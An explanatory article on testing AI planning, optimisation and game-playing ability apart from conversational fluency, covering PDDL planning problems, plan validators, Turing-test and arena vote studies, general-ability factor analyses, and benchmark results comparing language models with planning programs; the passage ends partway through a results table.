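# Measuring planning and strategic ability in AI systems separately from conversational fluency

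## Planning, optimisation and strategy as things that can be tested

An AI system's planning and strategic ability is its ability to choose actions that get results. Planning, in the narrow sense, is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Optimisation is finding a solution that scores as high as possible on a stated measure. Strategic reasoning is choosing actions whose value depends on what other agents will do. Researchers can test each separately from conversational fluency, which is the ability to produce language that people find natural, apt and convincing.

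Tests of planning and strategy need to cover two kinds of system. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can both plan and converse. Chess engines, route finders and other specialised programs do not converse, though some of them choose better than any person. A test that treats both kinds fairly has to score only the plan, the route or the moves. This is possible because computer science and mathematics define these problems exactly, so the quality of an answer does not depend on who or what produced it.

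### Planning problems

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. *An Introduction to the Planning Domain Definition Language* (Haslum, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2019) describes a planning system as one that takes a description of the problem and produces a plan, which is a sequence of the available actions that achieves the goal when carried out from the starting state.

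In a small example adapted from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026), a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the goal is to get the package to London. Loading puts the package on the truck, and is possible only when both are in the same city. Driving moves the truck and anything on it to the other city. Unloading leaves the package in the city where the truck is.

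One can solve this by hand by working forward from the actions possible at the start. In Paris, one can load the package or drive off and leave it behind. After loading it, one can drive to London or unload it again, which undoes the first step. Unloading the package in London achieves the goal, so the plan is to load, drive and unload.

The problem is easy because it has only six possible states. The truck is in one of two cities, and the package is in Paris, in London or on the truck. But each added object multiplies the number of states. One truck, ten cities and ten packages give 10 × 11¹⁰ states, or about 259 billion, and checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. A planner, human or machine, then needs a way to tell which actions are worth trying.

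Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out the notation for a competition, so that people could compare planning programs on the same problems. It covers only what they call the "physics" of a domain, meaning what can be true, which actions are possible and what each action changes. They left out advice on when to use each action, which is convenient for testers because working that out is the ability they want to test.

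A PDDL problem comes in two files, as Helmert, in *An Introduction to PDDL*, explains. The domain file holds the actions and the predicates, which are properties that can be true or false, such as a truck's being at a city. The problem file holds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. One domain file about trucks and packages therefore serves for any number of problems. The driving action might look like this:

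```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks, which a plan fills with actual trucks and cities. The precondition must be true before the action can be taken. The effect lists what changes, and every fact it leaves out stays the same.

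Even a tiny problem in this notation can have an obvious plan that fails. In an example from Ghallab and colleagues, a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home. Putting the dictionary in the briefcase and taking it to work fails, because moving the briefcase moves everything in it, including the paycheck. A working plan takes the paycheck out first. The rule that the contents move with the briefcase is not in the problem file, so one has to get it from the effects of the action that moves the briefcase.

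A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. In the Paris problem, "drive, unload" is invalid because there is nothing on the truck to unload. Driving to London, driving back, loading, driving and unloading is valid, but it takes five actions and the first two are unnecessary. The three-action plan is valid and the shortest, because the package has to be loaded, driven to London and unloaded, and each of these takes a separate action.

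Planning researchers call the search for any valid plan satisficing planning, and the search for a shortest one optimal planning. Corrêa and colleagues describe optimal planning as fundamentally harder. Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks on a table, illustrates why. Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks always works. Finding a shortest plan requires working out which blocks can stay where they are and which can go straight to their final place.

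The two tasks are also checked differently. A validator, a program that executes a plan step by step, can confirm that the plan reaches the goal, but it would also accept the silly five-action plan. Confirming that a plan is the shortest means showing that no shorter one exists. So "solved" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the test required any valid plan or the shortest one.

### Optimisation problems

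Finding a shortest plan is already a kind of optimisation. In other optimisation problems valid answers are plentiful and the whole difficulty lies in finding a good one. Suppose that a van leaves a depot, makes deliveries at four stops and returns. The distances in kilometres are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| A | | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| B | | | 3 | 8 |
| C | | | | 5 |

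The stops can be made in 24 orders, or 12 if a loop and its reverse count as one, and all of them complete the deliveries. The shortest route is A, B, C, D, at 4 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 20 kilometres, and the longest is 33 kilometres. A driver who always goes to the nearest unvisited stop would take D, A, B, C and cover 21 kilometres.

Here the result is a matter of degree. The nearest-stop driver's route is good, only one kilometre longer than the best, but a tester has to know the best route is 20 kilometres to see that. With four stops, anyone can find the best route by adding up the distances for twelve routes. With twenty stops there are more than a billion billion routes, and testers often have to score an answer without knowing the best one.

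Testers also have to state the measure in advance. If the aim is to get medicine to the customer at C as early as possible, the van should drive there first, and the 20-kilometre route becomes a poor answer.

### Games

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which other agents react to what a planner does, as roads and packages do not. Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, describes a game as having players who make moves and who each receive a payoff that depends on what everyone did. Each player therefore has to reason about the others' reasoning. A strategy is a complete set of instructions covering every situation in which the player may have to move.

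Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest game that shows the main ideas. Two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and two equal choices make a draw. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

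The other player gets the same number with the sign reversed. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to zero.

It is also a game of imperfect information, in which players cannot see everything that matters when they choose. In this game they cannot see the opponent's simultaneous choice, and in poker and bridge they cannot see the opponents' cards. Chess has perfect information, because both players see the whole board and know every earlier move. Holzman distinguishes this from knowledge of the game itself. Experienced bridge players know all the rules but still do not know who holds the ace.

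Hidden information changes how to play well. In chess, if the rules on repeated positions keep every game finite, then either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Holzman notes that nobody knows which of these is true, but in principle a player can secure that result with a fixed strategy, even if the opponent knows it. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices.

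The remedy is to choose at random in the right proportions. If a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. The most an opponent can gain on average is one measure of a strategy's exploitability. If the player instead picks each option a third of the time, every reply wins, draws and loses equally often, so the opponent's average gain is zero.

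When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) gives equal-chance play by both sides as the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. If one player mixes equally and the other always plays rock, the average payoff is still zero, but this is not an equilibrium because the first player could switch to paper and win every round while the other keeps playing rock.

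That case also shows that every test of strategic play has to choose what counts as good play. Against the player who always picks rock, the equilibrium strategy is safe but only breaks even on average, while paper wins every round. A test can measure whether any opponent could beat the system over the long run, or how much the system wins from the opponents it happens to meet. A system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so one score can't replace the other.

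Many games are not zero-sum. Holzman gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other, each of whom can keep right or left. They do well if they make the same choice and crash otherwise. "Both right" and "both left" are each an equilibrium, so the drivers need a convention or a chance to talk, because they cannot work out from the payoffs alone which one to expect.

### The systems and their equipment

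A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. Many current models also take in images and computer code. Before giving an answer or an action, a model may write reasoning tokens, which are text for its own use in which it tries out steps and corrects them. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the limit for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 65,536 reasoning tokens.

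On its own, a language model only turns text into text. To play a game or drive a simulated truck, it needs a harness, the software that gives it the task, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent as the combination of a model and a harness. A test of such an agent therefore measures both together, and the harness can change the result.

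Tests of systems that never converse need fewer safeguards against mistaking fluency for planning ability. A chess engine takes in a position and returns a move. A classical planner, a program written specifically for planning, takes in PDDL files and returns a plan. Neither gives an explanation that might impress an evaluator or answers questions about its reasons.

A score for either kind of system needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the result of a reference performer such as a person, a solver or random play. In the delivery problem, the nearest-stop rule gives one baseline of 21 kilometres, and the exact best route gives another of 20. A system that returns a 25-kilometre route has done much better than the worst order, but worse than the simple nearest-stop rule.

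Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If that data included a web page with the Paris problem and its solution, the model could reproduce the plan without working anything out. Corrêa and colleagues reduced this risk by generating new problems.

### Ability and performance

An ability is a lasting property of a system, whereas a performance is what the system does on one occasion. The study of language and mind usually calls these competence and performance, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A chess engine can meet this definition without wanting anything. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, interprets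 "trying" to mean that the system's output is best described as directed at the task.

Evaluators cannot observe an ability directly, and performance can mislead them about it. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a child may fail a test because she does not understand the wording of a question. A language model may likewise fail because of the format in which it has to answer. Burden imagines a dog scoring zero on a written intelligence test, at least partly because it cannot read. Success can also mislead, when it comes from memory or luck. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises evaluators for often treating good benchmark results as enough to establish an ability and bad ones as enough to rule it out.

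The test itself may be wrong. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A checker for the Paris problem that accepts only the exact words "load, drive, unload" is sound but incomplete, because it rejects the valid five-action plan. A checker that checks only that the plan ends with "unload" is unsound, because it accepts a plan that leaves the package in Paris.

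A test score is evidence of an ability to the extent that a system without the ability would have been unlikely to get it. Luck is the easiest alternative explanation to quantify. At each step of the three-action Paris plan, exactly two actions are possible, so a program that chooses by coin toss finds the plan one time in eight. One success is therefore weak evidence, but ten in a row would happen by coin toss only about once in a billion tries, which rules out luck. To also rule out a program that outputs "load, drive, unload" whatever the problem is, the tester has to vary the number of packages, the cities and the starting positions.

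With varied problems, testers can also report something more useful than a percentage. Burden observes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but if the problems were trivial, neither may be any good. He would rather relate success to difficulty and report, for instance, the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. That figure should stay the same if the tester swaps easy mazes for hard ones, and it can be used to predict performance on mazes outside the test, which Burden considers the point of testing. It is harder to obtain because the tester has to know what makes a problem difficult for that system. Burden asks, for example, what one should conclude about a chess program that beats a world champion and then loses to an amateur.

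The figure also needs to be reported with the budget the system was given. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within given limits on work and input. The same planner may handle ten packages in half an hour but only four in a minute.

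## Why fluent conversation is weak evidence of planning skill

Fluent conversation is weaker evidence of planning skill in a language model than in a person. Nearly everyone who can discuss a delivery route fluently can also work one out, but a model learns from text and could learn to write convincingly about routes without being able to find a good one.

*AI and its consequences for the written word* illustrates the mistake with the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's saying that what is dimly said is dimly thought. People impressed by a chatbot tend to infer from this that what is clearly said is clearly thought. That conclusion does not follow from the saying, although it may be true of a particular chatbot.

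### Language and thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" and not "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and social skill. "Drive the empty truck to London, then load the package that is in Paris" is grammatical, but the plan fails because the truck would be in London and the package in Paris.

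In the human brain, language is largely separate from other kinds of thinking. Brain scans of healthy adults show that the areas that respond when people hear, read or form sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically or work through computer programs. People with global aphasia lose nearly all ability to produce or understand language, yet some can still play chess and reason about cause and effect.

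This evidence shows that people can plan without depending on language, but language models may work differently. Mahowald and colleagues point out that models can learn non-linguistic abilities from text because it conveys so much human knowledge and reasoning. They judged that the models of the time, up to GPT-4, had nearly human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Models have improved greatly since then, and the best ones Corrêa and colleagues tested in 2026 rival specialised planners.

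Some fluent models plan well, but fluency does little to help a tester identify them, because bad planners write good English too. Fluency developed before planning ability, and nearly all models now have it. Mahowald and colleagues date substantial formal linguistic competence to models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### What human judges respond to

Conversation takes more than grammar, so a long enough chat might reveal how well a system thinks. Alan Turing relied on this idea when he proposed the Turing test in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. If interrogators could not tell the difference,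 the system would be chosen half the time.

In some games the model got only a short prompt, which told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background facts. In others the prompt added a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The systems won these shares of their games:

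| System | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | – |

Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its Turing test score, a rise of 37 points. Instructions to use slang do not help a model find a shorter route or win a game, so the higher score gives no reason to think its planning ability changed. ELIZA cannot plan anything, yet interrogators judged it to be human about as often as they did GPT-4o.

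Jones and Bergen ran another study with 15-minute games, in case five minutes was too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Interrogators still could not pick out the language models with the extra time.

More time would reveal planning ability only if interrogators used it to set planning problems, and they rarely asked such questions. In the five-minute games, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Ignorance could help a witness seem human, because interrogators who chose a witness as the human for not knowing something were right unusually often. Interrogators might have identified a model as a machine if it instantly found the best route through twenty stops. In UC San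 Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

A tester can instead ask for a solution and judge the answer, but then a good explanation may make a wrong answer convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they had more confidence in the right one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

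The researchers then varied the explanations while keeping the answers the same. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. They made participants more confident than explanations of 24 to 34 words, which made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which is no real difference.

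Most of these participants lacked expert knowledge of the questions, and a judge who can check an answer is harder to mislead. But checking a fifty-step plan by eye is slow and error-prone, so even an expert may rely on the explanation.

A model's explanations also do little to help people predict its behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

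Judgements like these also feed into public rankings on websites called arenas, where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. This doesn't prove a bias towards length, because a longer answer may be more complete.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried to separate style from the rest, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each AI model a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which will win. They added the differences in style:

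log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (weight × difference in style feature)

The features include length, bold text, lists and variety of vocabulary. Each weight measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning after accounting for which two models are being compared, and the models' strengths give an adjusted ranking. A difference of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. These effects are small. If two answers are otherwise even, 16.8% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Still, the adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

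The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true order of ability, since it agreed less well with other tests than the raw ranking did. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. On 38 models, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.64 for the fully adjusted one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One possible reason is that stronger models also write better-organised answers, so removing the effect of style removes some of the evidence of quality.

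Conversely, a system can plan well without being able to converse. A chess engine would fail any Turing test and get no votes in an arena, yet the best engines beat every human at chess. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* lists AlphaGo and AlphaStar among systems that have reached human level. They play Go and the video game StarCraft II, and neither can hold a conversation.

A milder form of this error affects language models. According to *RSI Arena*, reasoning for longer before a short final answer can raise a model's benchmark score but lower its human ratings. The reasoning improves the answer, but voters see only the answer itself.

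### The case for relying on general ability

Conversational fluency and planning skill may still be related. Votes in the French arena had a correlation of 0.72 with the benchmark index, and language models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others. If planning follows the same pattern, a tester could estimate it from a general score and skip the separate test.

Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor behind scores on different mental tests. Factor analysis finds a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests. If a hundred models take a dozen tests, and one number for each model can reproduce most of the differences in all twelve sets of scores, that number is a general factor.

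Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 model versions had complete scores across twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance in models' scores that the benchmarks share.

Other recent analyses also find that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance to it, based on 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. These three figures are shares of the total variance, so they are not strictly comparable with Zhu's. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

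General scores can also predict results on tests of practical work. Zhu took four benchmarks of professional tasks and multi-step tool use, hid each in turn, and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven benchmarks. That average accounted for 77% of the variance. These tasks take some planning, so this is good evidence for using general scores.

Together, these results give a rough estimate of how well conversation predicts multi-step work. A 77% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, the square root of 0.77. If human votes are related to multi-step work only through general ability, the correlation between votes and such work would be about 0.72 × 0.88 = 0.63. Squaring this shows that votes would account for about 40% of the variance in multi-step work. The inputs come from different sets of models, so the result is only a guide, but it suggests that conversation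 can help separate strong models from weak ones and is a poor way to choose between two strong ones.

Even this may overstate the connection, because part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Height and reading ability correlate among children because both increase with age, and newer models are likewise better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half the variance in the general factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain with 96 model versions. For choosing among models released in the same month, a general score is likely to be less informative than the headline correlations suggest.

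A correlation between fluency and planning also doesn't show how well the models plan. If the most fluent model solved 5% of a set of planning problems and the least fluent solved none, fluency and planning scores could correlate perfectly even though no model planned well. A correlation found among language models also doesn't apply to a chess engine, which would come last on almost every language benchmark.

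The general factor does not explain all the variance in benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a second component, which explains 7% of the variance and separates school-level arithmetic problems and coding from harder mathematics and science questions. It also reports a correlation of 0.04 between one coding benchmark and one test of difficult general knowledge. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models and settled on a structure with a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark. They found that as models grow, their scores can rise on one benchmark and fall on another.

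Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are, partly because they use different rules for when to stop adding factors. Zhu's rule kept only one factor, whereas *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number also depends on which tests are included. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work, but include no strategic games or formal planning problems. Comparing game results with a general leaderboard gives more direct evidence.

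### What a separate test must show

A separate planning test has to agree with other planning tests and provide information that a general-ability score does not. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Many benchmarks come with no evidence of either. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and, according to Zhu, found that only 53.4% offered any evidence that they measure what they claim to measure.

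Agreement between two tests is more convincing when their formats differ. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks agreed because they aimed to measure the same thing or because they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. Both mattered, but a shared format had about twice the effect of a shared subject. Two planning tests in which a language model grades written plans might therefore agree because the grader scores the same style highly in both.

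A test's name also doesn't guarantee that it measures what the name suggests. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so the rankings gave little reason to treat them as measures of two abilities. Tests of over-refusal, which is turning down harmless requests, were more distinct. Rankings on one of them, OR-Bench, were much closer to rankings on other over-refusal tests than to those on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

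The correlation between two planning tests has to be considered together with each test's correlation with general ability. Suppose that one test is based on written plans, another is based on moves in a simulated warehouse, and their scores correlate at 0.80. If each also correlates at 0.90 with a general score, general ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 between them, so their agreement is no evidence of a separate planning ability.

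Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.80 with each other but only 0.60 with the general score. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 (0.60 × 0.60) between them. The partial correlation, which is the correlation among models of equal general ability, is (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69. The two tests would then share something substantial that the general score doesn't measure.

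Zhu proposes a fuller procedure for new benchmarks. The tester removes the effect of release date from all the scores and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The tester also hides the new benchmark's scores and predicts them from the other benchmarks, once using their plain average and once using several factors. If the several factors predict the scores better, the new benchmark shares something with the others that a single average doesn't capture.

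These checks can disagree. Zhu's four benchmarks of professional work did not form a separate factor, but several factors together explained slightly more of their variance than the average did (81% versus 77%). The average explained more under another family of prediction methods, but those methods fit the data less well.

The prediction check also needs other benchmarks that involve the ability being tested. If none of them involves planning, scores on an excellent planning test may be hard to predict from them, but scores that are mostly noise would be too. To tell the two tests apart, testers need evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as whether models with higher planning scores also produce shorter routes for a real delivery company.

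## Setting planning problems whose answers a program can check

In a formal planning test, a validator executes the plan that a system returns, so a persuasive explanation earns no credit. The tester chooses the kinds of problem, generates new examples, and runs dedicated planning programs on the same examples to find out how hard they are.

### Choosing domains and generating problems

Systems do well in some domains, or sets of rules, and badly in others, so a test needs several. Corrêa and colleagues used eight from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Blocksworld is one of them. In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. In Childsnack, a kitchen makes sandwiches and serves them to children, some of whom have allergies.

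Well-known domains allow comparison with older results, but models' training data probably includes a lot about them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) therefore adds two new domains to three classic ones: assigning internet traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds.

A program called a problem generator then produces random starting states and goals. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems in each domain and controlled difficulty mainly through the number of objects. The Blocksworld problems have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the Miconic problems have between 1 and 470 passengers. This wide range matters because a test can't distinguish two systems if both solve every problem or both solve none.

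The number of objects and the length of the shortest plan are only rough guides to a problem's difficulty. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that long plans in Gripper, a domain about carrying balls, repeat a simple pattern, while a Blocksworld problem with a short plan may have goals that interfere with each other.

A tester who wants to grade problems by plan length can estimate that length without solving them. One old technique from planning research is to assume that actions never undo anything, so that a block stays free even after another is placed on it, and then add up roughly how many actions each part of the goal would take. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), these estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true length of the shortest plan, compared with 0.66 for the number of objects. The comparison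 covers only problems whose shortest plans have at most 12 actions.

The tester also has to decide what information and tools to give the model. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The ban on tools matters because a model that can run code could write a planning program and use it to solve the problem, which is a useful ability but different from planning itself. On a leaderboard for models that write the guidance for a search program, GPT-5's best programs solved 450 of 720 problems from the same eight domains.

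### Checking a plan

Blocksworld is small enough to check by hand. A robot hand moves one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block, but only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. It can put the block it holds on the table or stack it on a clear block.

Suppose that block C is on block A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. An obvious plan is to move C out of the way, put A on B, and then put B on C. A validator executes it like this:

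| Step | Action | What the validator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Possible. The hand holds C, and A is clear. |
| 2 | Put down C | Possible. C is on the table. |
| 3 | Pick up A | Possible. The hand holds A. |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Possible. A is on B, so B is no longer clear. |
| 5 | Pick up B | Impossible. B is not clear. |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached. |

The plan is invalid, although it takes the two goals in a sensible-looking order and uses only real actions. Putting B on C before putting A on B gives a valid plan, also of six actions. If the bad plan stopped after step 4, every action would be possible, but the validator would still reject it because B would still be on the table.

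Most of the studies described here check plans with a validator called VAL, which also reports the first step that fails and the condition that was missing. Human judges, by contrast, often give the benefit of the doubt to a plausible plan that could not be carried out, as Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*.

Language models have also been unreliable checkers. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that models in earlier studies approved many wrong plans. With better instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own plans action by action and revised them, which raised its success on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. The researchers still used VAL to calculate those percentages, because otherwise the model would raise its score whenever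 it approved a wrong plan.

A validator can only execute a plan it can parse, so a good plan can fail because of its formatting. OpenAI's o1-preview did not always keep to the required format, so Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used another model to convert its answers to PDDL. This avoids marking a plan wrong for its formatting, but the converter could accidentally repair a plan or break one. The alternative is to count unreadable answers as failures and report how many there were. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked for complete plans, only 1.3% of the answers were malformed, too few to matter.

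### Running planning programs on the same problems

Dedicated planning programs make a good baseline because they accept the same PDDL files as the models and work in any domain. Corrêa and colleagues ran three of them, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. LAMA, which was common in earlier studies of language models, solved 204 of the 360 problems. DecStar solved 227 and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. Both had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

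The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. GPT-5 solved 205 problems, matching LAMA but trailing Scorpion Maidu by 29. Testers who used only LAMA could have concluded that GPT-5 plans as well as a specialised program. They have plenty of baselines to choose from, because the competition has run since 1998, and *Planner Museum* (by Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues) treats it as a record of how the programs have changed. To claim that a model rivals the state of the art, testers need to compare it with recent winners.

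People are a useful baseline for small problems. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave each of 50 people one Blocksworld problem with three to five blocks, and 39 produced a valid plan. On a problem with 477 blocks, a person's score would probably depend more on patience than on planning ability.

### PlanBench and the early failures

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) was the standard early test. It combines a problem generator, a translator between PDDL and English, a planning program and a validator. Besides plan generation, it tests single skills such as predicting the result of an action. Its best-known part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks.

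Early models did badly on this test. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 was given one solved example and solved 206 of the 600 problems when they were written in English, but only 75 when the same problems were written in PDDL. A large part of its difficulty therefore came from the format.

To test whether GPT-4 was working from the stated rules or from what it already knew about blocks, the researchers also used obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem and leaves its structure unchanged. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". A block on the table has the property "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". Drew McDermott had introduced obfuscation to the planning competition in 1998 to check that programs did not depend on knowing the domain. Renaming does not affect a planning program, which treats names as arbitrary labels.

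GPT-4 did much worse when the problems were disguised. It solved 26 of the 600 when the disguise used misleading words and 12 when it used random strings. The researchers concluded that its successes probably came from matching patterns, since changing the names should not affect reasoning.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained to reason before answering and did far better. These are the numbers solved out of 600, without a solved example:

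| Names in the problem | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Fast Downward, a planning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 210 | 587 | 600 |
| Misleading words | 1 | 317 | 600 |
| Random strings | 0 | 224 | 600 |

o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each. The problems in the top row were small, so a tester who had only that row might have concluded that the model had almost mastered Blocksworld.

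Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of them impossible but produced a full plan for 54. A test in which every problem has a solution would miss this weakness, as well as the opposite weakness of giving up on solvable problems. With random names, o1-preview wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

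### Newer models against the best planning programs

The problems in the study by Corrêa and colleagues are much harder than those in PlanBench, and some plans run to more than a thousand actions. The study's first version, from November 2025, did not include the newest models. The revised version of May 2026 includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 of the 360 problems, more than any of the planning programs. Within OpenAI's GPT series, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

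The results by domain, out of 45, show where Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best planning program differ. The last column gives Gemini's results on an obfuscated version of the same problems:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
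| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
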